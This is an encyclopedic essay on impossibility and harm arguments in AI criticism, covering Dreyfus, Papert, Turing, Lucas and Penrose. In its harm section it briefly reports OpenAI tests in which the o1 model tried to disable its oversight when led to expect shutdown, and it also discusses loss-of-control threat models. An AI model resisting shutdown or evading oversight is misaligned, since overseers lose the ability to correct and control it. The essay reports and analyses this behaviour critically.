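# Impossibility arguments and harm arguments in the criticism of AI, 1965 to 2026

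## What counts as an impossibility argument and what counts as a harm argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, holding a conversation or recognising a face. It has had critics from the start. Some argue that machines will never do some of these things, and others argue that building or using the machines does damage. Many critics have made both arguments at once, even though the two seem to conflict, since a machine that does not work would threaten nobody.

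An impossibility argument is an argument that machines cannot do something that intelligence requires. A harm argument is an argument that building or using AI is dangerous, unjust or degrading. A mixed argument is that AI does harm because it cannot do what companies sell it for or what buyers use it for. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is a clear modern example. It discusses MIDAS, a program that the state of Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

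### What the critics were looking at

Critics have meant different things by "machine" at different times. Symbolic AI, dominant until the late 1980s, consists of explicit symbols and hand-written rules. A programmer decides what the symbols stand for and which steps are allowed, and the computer carries out the steps. Logic Theorist, a symbolic program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon, used rules of thumb to search for proofs. It soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018).

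A neural network is made of simple units joined by numerical weights and contains no such rules. Training adjusts the weights, example after example, until the network produces the right outputs. The units between input and output need not represent anything a person could name. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict text. Language models underlie ChatGPT and are now the core of most AI systems.

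In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked in a philosophy journal whether machines can think. Logic Theorist and the Perceptron, an early neural network, appeared around 1957. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that programmed intelligence would hit a limit, published his first attack in 1965. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed what the simplest neural networks could not compute. Symbolic AI received most of the funding and filled most of the journals until neural networks revived in the 1980s. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT in 2022.

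### In principle, by this method, or not soon

"Cannot" covers claims of very different strength. A claim about a limit in principle is a strong one, because it applies to every possible computer, whatever its program, size or method. William Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, because computability is itself a logical or mathematical notion. Computer scientists have accepted proofs of this kind, such as the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but no such proof about thinking has been generally accepted.

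Critics still make impossibility arguments. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches human general intelligence, is impossible, "not merely distant or difficult". They reason that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing will help where nobody can construct an adequate model. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history does not converge to the average over all possible histories.

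They illustrate the idea with a borrowed gamble. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But almost every individual player drifts towards ruin, losing about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. They argue that machine learning assumes the situations a system will meet come from the same distribution as its training data, and that this assumption fails in a non-ergodic world.

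Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument shows that when the distribution shifts, good results in training no longer guarantee good results afterwards. The weak point is the step from there to "impossible", because the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. Humans, whom they regard as wholly material systems, cope with novel situations without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no one could ever obtain a model of a brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. This is a limit on human modellers, and it would take a further argument to show that it applies to every machine they might train.

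A limit of a method applies to only one way of building AI. For example, *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) rejects the belief that larger networks and datasets will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but assumes that AGI is possible. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, similarly argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. He has proposed a different kind of network in their place. Critics who argue for such a limit may still expect human-level AI fairly soon. LeCun said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND.

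"Not soon" is the mildest claim, and it comes in weaker and stronger forms. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) separates weak sceptics, who accept long-range forecasting but dispute the rate of progress, from strong sceptics, who doubt that anyone can make such forecasts meaningfully. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 2070, as of 2020, to about 2033 by early 2026, though on a less demanding definition than many experts use. Forecasts also vary widely with the definition. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

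One of Turing's predictions shows how impossibility claims of different strengths can fare differently in hindsight. He proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, no program had come near this standard by the end of the century. Gonçalves (2025) writes in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that language models now pass, and that they learned language from patterns of use, without hand-crafted rules. On this test, then, the claim that machines would not pass by 2000 was right, the claim that they never would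 was wrong, and the claim that they would not pass with hand-written rules looks largely right.

### Which harm, and what it needs from the machine

Harm arguments differ first in the alleged harm. One is injustice, as in the Michigan case. Another is that reliance on computers degrades human judgment, which worried Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who asked what computers ought not to do even if they could. A third is misuse. Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, 2024) quotes Amazon's security chief, who said in a discussion of attackers' use of generative AI that attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day in six or seven months. The fourth is loss of control, the fear that machines more capable than people will act against human interests and that nobody will be able to stop them. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had raised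 this fear by the 1960s.

Two research communities have since formed around different parts of this list. AI ethics deals mainly with discrimination, labour, accountability and power in systems now in use, while AI safety deals mainly with loss of control and catastrophe from highly capable systems.

Harm arguments also differ in whether the harm occurs only if the machine fails, only if it succeeds, or in either case. Education is a good example of the third kind. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a reply to Newton, Benjamin Riley describes students' temptation to let a chatbot replace the effortful thinking that school exists to foster.

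| Dependence on capability | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the machine to fail | A program accuses honest benefit claimants of fraud (Raji and colleagues) | An accurate program would have left them alone |
| Needs the machine to succeed | A system outwits the people trying to switch it off | An incompetent system could not |
| Stands either way | Students hand their thinking to a chatbot (*Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*) | They lose the practice whether the essay is good or bad |

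The type of harm does not determine which row an argument belongs in. Face recognition can do injustice by matching the wrong man or by correctly identifying everyone at a demonstration. Loss of control is even harder to place, because the machine has to be good at acting but bad at doing what its makers intended.

Raji and colleagues miss this when they call the fear of losing control premature. They write that if the danger of AI is that it will work too well, then it must first work at all. The logic is sound, but they also take the fear to presuppose that the industry can make its systems carry out any clearly stated objective, and many people who hold the fear say that developers cannot reliably do this. Their judgment also dates from 2022. Two years later Newton cited OpenAI's own tests of its model o1, in which the model tried to disable its oversight in 5 per cent of cases when it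 was led to expect a shutdown. OpenAI designed the test to draw out such behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The test does show that the model was capable of making the attempt and was not controlled well enough to keep it from trying.

Their broader warning is more convincing. They borrow the term criti-hype from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims but treats the result as bad instead of good. Any harm argument that depends on the machine working risks being criti-hype. Whether it is depends on whether the capability is exaggerated, which can change from one year to the next.

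### What follows from what

If AGI were proved impossible, there would be no danger of losing control to it. Landgrebe and Smith draw this comfort in the subtitle of the book they are defending, *AI without fear*. Misplaced trust in machines would still cause harm. Michigan's program, for example, accused people of fraud, and that did not depend on whether AGI can exist. If anything, the proof would make matters worse, because users who trusted a machine with work beyond its abilities could no longer hope that a later version would deserve the trust.

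An impossibility argument removes the danger of losing control of AI only if it shows a limit on what machines can do, and only if that limit holds in principle. A proof that computers cannot feel, or cannot really understand, would not change their behaviour. A chess program, for example, wins without understanding anything. If an argument shows only that one method is limited, a later method could still bring the danger, and an argument that machines will not reach some ability soon only postpones it.

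Even less follows from the claim that AI is possible. AI might still do no harm, or do harm only when people put it to bad use. An argument for catastrophe needs further premises about what such a system would aim at, what access it would have and why people would fail to stop it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks disputes of this kind into their premises. It compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a misaligned AI could kill everyone, with an opponent who thinks this highly improbable, and finds that at root they disagree about whether the argument for the risk is testable and whether it describes a coherent causal path. Neither disagreement is about whether a machine can be intelligent. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very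 unlikely and speculative". She was judging how probable a harm is, which doesn't commit her to any limit on what machines can do.

Popular accounts of the debate tend to simplify these distinctions. Newton's essay in Platformer sorts critics into a camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks" and a camp that thinks it "is real and dangerous". Riley replied with eight groups of sceptics and a separate entry for the psychologist Gary Marcus, and found that only one group came close to Newton's first camp. Marcus himself, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called the choice a false dichotomy and pointed out that sceptics about AI's abilities tend to document its risks as well. His own position combines a claim about the limits of a method with a harm argument, and the two don't conflict. He told Newton that powerful AI will come, though probably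 not from generative AI alone, and he wants a regulator for the systems that already exist.

### Turing's list of 1950

Impossibility arguments and harm arguments were already mixed together before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed. Turing's paper states and answers nine objections to the idea that machines can think. They appeal to the soul, fear of the consequences, mathematical logic, consciousness, various things machines supposedly cannot do, the lack of originality that Ada Lovelace saw in Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, the continuity of the nervous system, the informality of human behaviour, and extrasensory perception. All but the appeal to fear are impossibility arguments of some kind.

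Several of Turing's replies depend on how strong a claim "cannot" makes. The mathematical objection starts from a limit in principle, which Turing had helped to prove, that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. He accepted this limit but not the conclusion that machines must fall short of the human intellect, because nobody had shown that the intellect is free of such limits. Against the claim that a machine could never be kind, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream, he replied that people were generalising to all machines from the ones they had seen, which were small and built for narrow purposes. He read Lovelace more gently, as having no evidence that would justify crediting the Engine with originality, though her evidence did not show that no machine could have it.

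The objection Turing called "Heads in the Sand" differs from the others. It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". This turns a harm argument into an impossibility argument without adding any evidence. Turing thought the objection too flimsy to refute and suggested consolation instead. He also thought it common. People like to believe that they are superior to the rest of creation, he wrote, and intellectuals most of all, since they value thinking more than others do.

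The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fear of thinking machines is no reason to believe that machines cannot think, but might be a good reason not to build them, for somebody who believed that they could be built. The same fear is therefore used in two arguments that need opposite assumptions about capability. Turing did not think the fear absurd. In a lecture of about 1951, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

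Turing named nobody who held the "heads in the sand" objection, and admitted that people seldom put it so openly. Even if he was right about their motives, that would not refute the other eight objections. At least one of his contemporaries, the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, made both an impossibility argument and a harm argument. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He also warned that the idea of thinking like machines served political dogmas hostile to human happiness and weakened the religious beliefs that supported social conduct. He feared harm from the idea of the thinking machine, which could occur even if nobody ever built one.

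### Three statements, sorted

J. R. Lucas wrote in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1961) that "no machine can be a complete or adequate model of the mind". This is an impossibility argument, and it asserts a limit in principle, since Lucas considers embodying a formal system essential to being a machine. It alleges no harm and leaves open how much an inadequate model of the mind could do.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) claims that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". Taken by itself, this is a claim about the limits of one method. The grounds for it are harder to classify, because the paper draws partly on arguments from Gödel's theorem and on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. Those arguments, if they work, count against every computer program,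 and the paper could have made a broader claim. If they fail, the claim about neural networks has to rest on what the paper takes from neuroscience and learning theory.

Raji and colleagues write that "deployed AI systems often do not work". This claim describes products in use by 2022 and sets no limit on what AI could do. Three of the four groups of failure in their catalogue are faults of engineering, deployment or salesmanship, which could in principle be fixed. The remaining group consists of impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a person's face, and there the argument is fully mixed, because it concerns both impossibility and harm. A face does not contain that information, so no program, however large, and no human examiner could extract it.

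## Dreyfus's argument that programmed intelligence would hit a limit

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. According to Brey (2001), his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT was on the way to building a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist, and then wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In that paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that digital computers would never do much of what people do every day, and that research was already close to the limit. He argued almost entirely from impossibility, and the only harm he alleged was wasted time and money.

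### Predictions and disappointments

Dreyfus began with a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, who had helped write the Logic Theorist program. Simon said that some machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

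Eight years later Dreyfus saw the same pattern in every part of the field, with early success on easy tasks, large claims and then unexpected difficulty. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after Anthony Oettinger built the first mechanical dictionary, and Oettinger came to think the outlook was grim. Pattern recognition programs could read Morse code and hand-printed letters, but most relied on features a programmer had chosen.

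A slowdown like this could have meant only that the problems were hard. Dreyfus compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon, but the comparison assumes that their methods could not reach their goal. To show that, he needed to say what people do that programs cannot.

### Three human abilities

Fringe consciousness is marginal awareness of things outside one's attention, such as a ticking clock that one notices only when it stops. Dreyfus found it in a chess player's spoken report, which began by noting that an opposing rook was undefended. The player then went through moves and replies one by one, which Dreyfus called "counting out". The player could hardly have found the rook by counting out, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers well under 100 positions per move. Dreyfus concluded that cues from the whole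 board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, which he called "zeroing in". Simon's group assumed that players search unconsciously, but Dreyfus asked why the player would ever switch to slow, conscious counting if the unconscious search were so fast and accurate.

Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what does not. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning program for logic problems. Before it ran, they sorted its twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, which changed a formula a lot, and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that people, rather than the program, had done it.

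Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the task requires. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who had become pessimistic about it. In a short story, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out. He thought that giving the computer an encyclopedia would not help, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

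Dreyfus thought that recognising complex patterns took all three abilities together. People can tell that an unfamiliar painting is a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if they could never list the traits that all Cézannes share.

### From a difference to a limit

All this shows at most that people and programs work differently, and a different method might still reach the same results. Dreyfus acknowledged that nobody could say in advance how closely clever rules of thumb might approximate human performance. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain obeys the laws of physics and a computer can solve the equations. But he considered this impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

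Dreyfus argued that a digital computer accepts only discrete and unambiguous information, and that information in everyday life does not come in that form. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past performance, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes, and one that rules some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Adding a second program to decide which facts matter leaves open how that program would decide. Interpreting language is circular, because a word and its context each help to fix the other's meaning.

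Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that only two of them were open to programming.

| Area | Examples | Verdict in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context play no part | Learning nonsense syllables, looking up words one by one | Programmable |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on unstated context | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Not programmable |
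| Simple formal: explicit rules and manageable calculation | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, simple logic | Programmable |
| Complex formal: explicit rules but too many possibilities | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Programmable to a small extent |

The whole argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. A digital computer can process only information that is discrete, explicit and unambiguous.
2. In everyday activity nobody can list in advance the facts that may matter, and the meaning of each depends on the others.
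3. A program that tries to make all this explicit will either leave out something that matters or never finish.
4. People avoid the problem through fringe consciousness, essence/accident discrimination and ambiguity tolerance.
5. No program on a digital computer can have these abilities or do the same work by other means.
6. Therefore no digital computer will match people in everyday activity.
7. Progress has slowed in the fields that need these abilities, so the limit is probably near.

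The argument depends mostly on step 5, which looks plausible only because step 1 is ambiguous. A digital computer works on discrete symbols, ultimately ones and zeros, but those symbols need not stand for facts like the horse's allergy. In a simulated brain they would stand for physical and chemical quantities, as Dreyfus noted. His concession about the brain therefore implies that a digital machine could behave intelligently without any list of everyday facts. He wrote about all digital computers, but his argument applies only to symbolic AI, the method in which a program's symbols stand for the things the task is about.

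The title refers to the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Dreyfus concluded from the comparison that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines, and he advised researchers to have people and computers work together in the short run and to look to non-digital machines in the long run. In the memorial article *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, White (2019) emphasises the advice about cooperation, which has proved sounder than the advice to wait for different hardware.

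### The four assumptions of 1972

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), expanded the paper into a book and asked why researchers were still so confident. He blamed four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works through something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be put in formal terms, whether or not people use it in that form.
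- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which independent symbols can represent.

Dreyfus challenged the biological assumption with evidence that nerve cells act partly as analogue devices, though few researchers relied on that assumption by then. An example from his 1965 paper shows how the psychological and epistemological assumptions differ. A chemical solution settles into equilibrium without solving any equations, yet equations describe what it does. Similarly, people might follow no rules, which would make the psychological assumption false, but their behaviour might still have a formal description. That description would be enough for someone who only wanted to build a machine. Dreyfus replied that much human knowledge, such as a sense of what is relevant, has no formal version.

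Dreyfus held that AI needed at least one of the four assumptions to be true. Refuting an assumption removes a reason to expect success but does not show that the effort will fail, so the book still depended on something like step 5. The book also gave the body a larger role. Dreyfus wrote that anyone who holds the psychological and epistemological assumptions must explain intelligence without mentioning that humans have bodies.

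### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI with Minsky at MIT, never finished his long, angry reply to Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that what computers can do has a limit, that the field is stagnant, and that the limit is near.

Papert agreed that computers have logical limits but went further than Turing, saying that people have the same ones. He argued that Dreyfus's betting program looks inferior only when compared with someone who takes every relevant fact into account, which no real bettor does. Papert called this comparison the "superhuman human fallacy". He added that knowing a limit exists does not help a researcher who does not know where it is.

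Papert complained that Dreyfus's case for stagnation relied on early experiments, many of them from an anthology published in 1963. Researchers had since moved on to specialised technical problems, he argued, and an outsider could mistake this for a standstill. Nobody thinks aviation has stalled just because the people who now advance it do not build whole aeroplanes. Dreyfus had also contrasted the moon project, which was well under way, with machines for reading print, which were always said to be almost ready. Papert replied that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that several dozen kinds of print reader were already on sale. He also defended Simon against the charge of hiding his failures. The 1962 article that Dreyfus took for the announcement of a chess program described rules for human players to try out, and four months later Simon and his colleagues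 called the existing programs mediocre. Papert was right about the article, but by the time he wrote, the ten years Simon had given for a computer to become chess champion had passed without one doing so.

Dreyfus's claim that the limit was near rested on his claim that progress had stagnated. Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from small projects on the machines of the 1950s and early 1960s. Even if a task had defeated those machines, one with a million times the capacity might manage it. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The "twenty" came from Dreyfus's remark that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert's figure of about seven legal moves per position gives 7²⁰, or roughly 80,000 trillion, sequences. At a million sequences a second, the search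 would take about 2,500 years. Checkers programs therefore did not win by searching every sequence, and checkers differed from chess only in degree.

Papert's "unthinkable fallacy" is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. He applied it to the argument that a program could not interpret English because the meaning of words depends on context and the context depends on the words. By the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x depends on y and y depends on x. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. The example shows that mutual dependence does not by itself make a problem unsolvable. Papert had no program that resolved it for English, however, and he admitted that ambiguity was a serious unsolved problem.

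Papert thought that building a mildly intelligent robot was mainly a matter of money, staff and machine size. He was partly right, since the systems that eventually worked needed enormous computers. But they also relied on neural networks, an approach he was about to help discredit.

In the preface, Papert sympathised with people in the humanities who feared that computers threatened society, its values and the human self-image. But he called it cowardice to respond by hiring philosophers who promised that computers would get no further, and he thought people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusion. This is Turing's "heads in the sand" objection applied to a particular group of readers. It fits them better than Dreyfus, who didn't discuss a threat to society in his 1965 paper. Dreyfus did have a stake in the outcome, though. In a passage that Papert quotes, he admitted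 that intelligent machines would be acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists, the philosophers of lived experience whose ideas he drew on. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but Papert had identified a real problem with impossibility arguments, because anyone who believed Dreyfus's had no reason to prepare for machines that worked.

### The chess game

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

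He was right about that sentence. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he said that significant developments in two of his four areas, including the one that covered chess, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If it was not, the "near" limit lay beyond the ability of most human players, and if it was, Dreyfus had no reliable way of locating limits. The game itself proved little, since Dreyfus was no master, but an ordinary digital computer had made the paper's account of chess out of date within about two years.

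### What Dreyfus changed

By the 1980s many researchers shared Dreyfus's low opinion of symbolic AI, as the British mathematician James Lighthill largely had in 1973. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, called it a "degenerating research program", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research that has stopped producing successes. They argued that it failed because researchers assumed that every area of life has a theory behind it. A child who has played with water and sand for years knows how they behave, but this knowledge may be a skill built from thousands of cases rather than a set of facts and rules.

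The Dreyfus brothers were less critical of neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the Perceptron, had wanted machines to learn to distinguish patterns without being given rules that described them. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) persuaded most researchers that this was a dead end, although its proofs covered only networks with a single layer. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to networks with more layers would be sterile, and invited others to check it. Papert came close to the mistake he had accused Hubert Dreyfus of making, which was to take a failure of imagination for an impossibility.

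Dreyfus and Dreyfus also doubted that networks would succeed easily, and wrote that the approach might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Their doubt was about generalisation. A network that has learned from examples must treat new cases of the same type in the same way, which requires some standard for what counts as the same type. If the designer sets that standard by restricting the answers in advance, the intelligence is the designer's, but without any restriction the network may generalise in ways that no person would. They suggested that, to share the human sense of what is reasonable, a network might need the size and structure of a brain, human needs and emotions, and a body that can be hurt.

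In their 1988 essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe Hubert's old prediction as one of trouble for "symbolic information processing". His 1965 paper had made a broader claim, that machines able to handle non-formal activity "could not be digital computers". Its bibliography lists nothing by Rosenblatt, though the Perceptron was several years old. In 1988 the brothers treated Rosenblatt's networks as a serious possibility and said that a digital computer could simulate them. They thus gave up the claim about digital computers but kept the one about symbols and rules.

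*What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) is a reissue of the 1972 book with a long new introduction about neural networks. Symbolic AI was by then in decline, according to the publisher's description. By adding "still" to the title, Dreyfus maintained his impossibility claim after the approach it first targeted had lost its dominance.

### The claims against the systems of 2025 and 2026

Dreyfus was wrong about chess on both counts. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue combined hand-written rules for judging positions with a search of some 200 million positions a second, so even the older kind of program could exceed the supposed limit once the machine was large enough, as Papert had argued. Today a program on a phone can beat any human player.

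Dreyfus's description of how people play chess has held up much better. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves in a position, and a search then examines them. This process is close to zeroing in followed by counting out, and it runs entirely on digital hardware.

Dreyfus was right that dictionaries and hand-written grammar would not produce good translations of unrestricted text, and they failed for roughly the reasons he and Bar-Hillel gave. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no imaginable program could handle his sentence about the pen. Language models now translate such sentences without trouble. They translate everyday prose fluently between widely used languages, though they do worse in languages with little written text. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, then repeatedly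 adjusts each word's numbers based on the other words. "Pen" and "toy box" help to settle each other's meaning, much as in Papert's equations, and nobody has to list the sizes of pens and boxes.

Pattern recognition has developed similarly. In 1965 Dreyfus listed "None" as the kind of program suited to recognising varied and distorted patterns. Phones now recognise their owners' faces in poor light and with new glasses, using networks trained on examples instead of handwritten lists of traits. The networks also make mistakes that people do not, such as misreading a picture after changes too slight for a person to see. These mistakes support Dreyfus's view that people and machines recognise things differently, but not his view that digital machines cannot recognise such patterns.

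His claim about symbolic AI has therefore held up well for language and perception, but badly for chess. Nobody has proved that a large enough set of hand-written rules could never translate well, but researchers tried for decades and then found methods that worked better. The claim about all digital computers is false for all three tasks. The brothers' later claim about bodies is harder to judge. Language models count against it, because they have no bodies and still generalise well across a wide range of written tasks. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so a defender could say that they acquired the human sense of what matters from that text.

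Others have judged Dreyfus's predictions more generously. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, written around 2012, called his analysis astoundingly prescient for 1965. They credited him with spotting the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty, and with seeing why ambiguity would be a problem. They also thought he pushed his predictions to extremes, and they rejected his later statement that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. One reader objected that Dreyfus said "never" to everything, and that anyone who does this will look wise whenever progress is slow. Armstrong answered that Dreyfus also had the right reasons. That is a good answer for translation, because Dreyfus's reasons explain which programs failed and why. It is weaker for chess, where similar reasons led him to expect a barrier that faster machines and better programs soon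 overcame.

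## Arguments from logic, meaning and computational complexity

Dreyfus argued from the way existing programs failed, so better programs could weaken his case. Other critics have looked for a limit that no program could get past. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose started from a theorem of logic, John Searle from a thought experiment about meaning, and Iris van Rooij and colleagues from the mathematics of how long computations take. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it possible to check what each argument led people to expect.

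### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with fixed rules for deriving further statements. It is consistent if the rules never lead to both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. He constructed a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof in this system". If the system could prove it, the statement would be false and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, so the statement is true.

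Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this theorem against the idea that the mind is a machine:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the truths about numbers that it can establish are those that some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel statement that the machine cannot establish.
3. A human being can see that this statement is true.
4. Therefore no machine can do everything a mind can do.

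An obvious reply is to give the machine the missing statement as a new axiom. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with its own Gödel statement, and that even a machine that kept adding such statements automatically, without end, would leave some statement unproved. Four decades later, in a retrospect also titled *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. Gödel's theorem gave him "something more", because it raises the question of truth as well as proof.

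The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To assert the statement outright, a person has to know that the system is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the person were a machine and this were the person's own system, the person could not prove its consistency either.

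Lucas spent much of his paper on this difficulty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that people abandon contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, partly because thought would be impossible without assuming it.

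An assumption may be false even if people cannot do without it. Lucas himself mentioned early, informal set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians found a contradiction in it. A mathematician who trusted that theory could have "seen" that its Gödel statement was true and been wrong, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the one that says it has no proof. A machine could also assume its own consistency without proof, which is all that Lucas showed people doing. In a 1962 reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas*, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He pointed out that Lucas has a similar limitation, since he cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everybody else can.

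Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried to repair step 3 with the following argument. Suppose I am a certain machine, F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F together with the statement "I am F" leads only to truths, and the Gödel statement of that enlarged system must be true. The enlarged system cannot prove it, yet I have just done so using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F. So I am not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the argument fails because "I know that my reasoning is sound" leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The repaired argument therefore needs the same self-knowledge as the original.

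Lucas's argument predicts only that each machine will miss at least one truth, and he granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. He even allowed that a very complicated device might one day answer its own Gödel question correctly, but said that it would then no longer count as a machine, so no experiment could refute his claim. Penrose made a more testable claim, that a computer could not even convincingly imitate a person who understands mathematics if someone questioned it for long enough.

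### The Chinese Room

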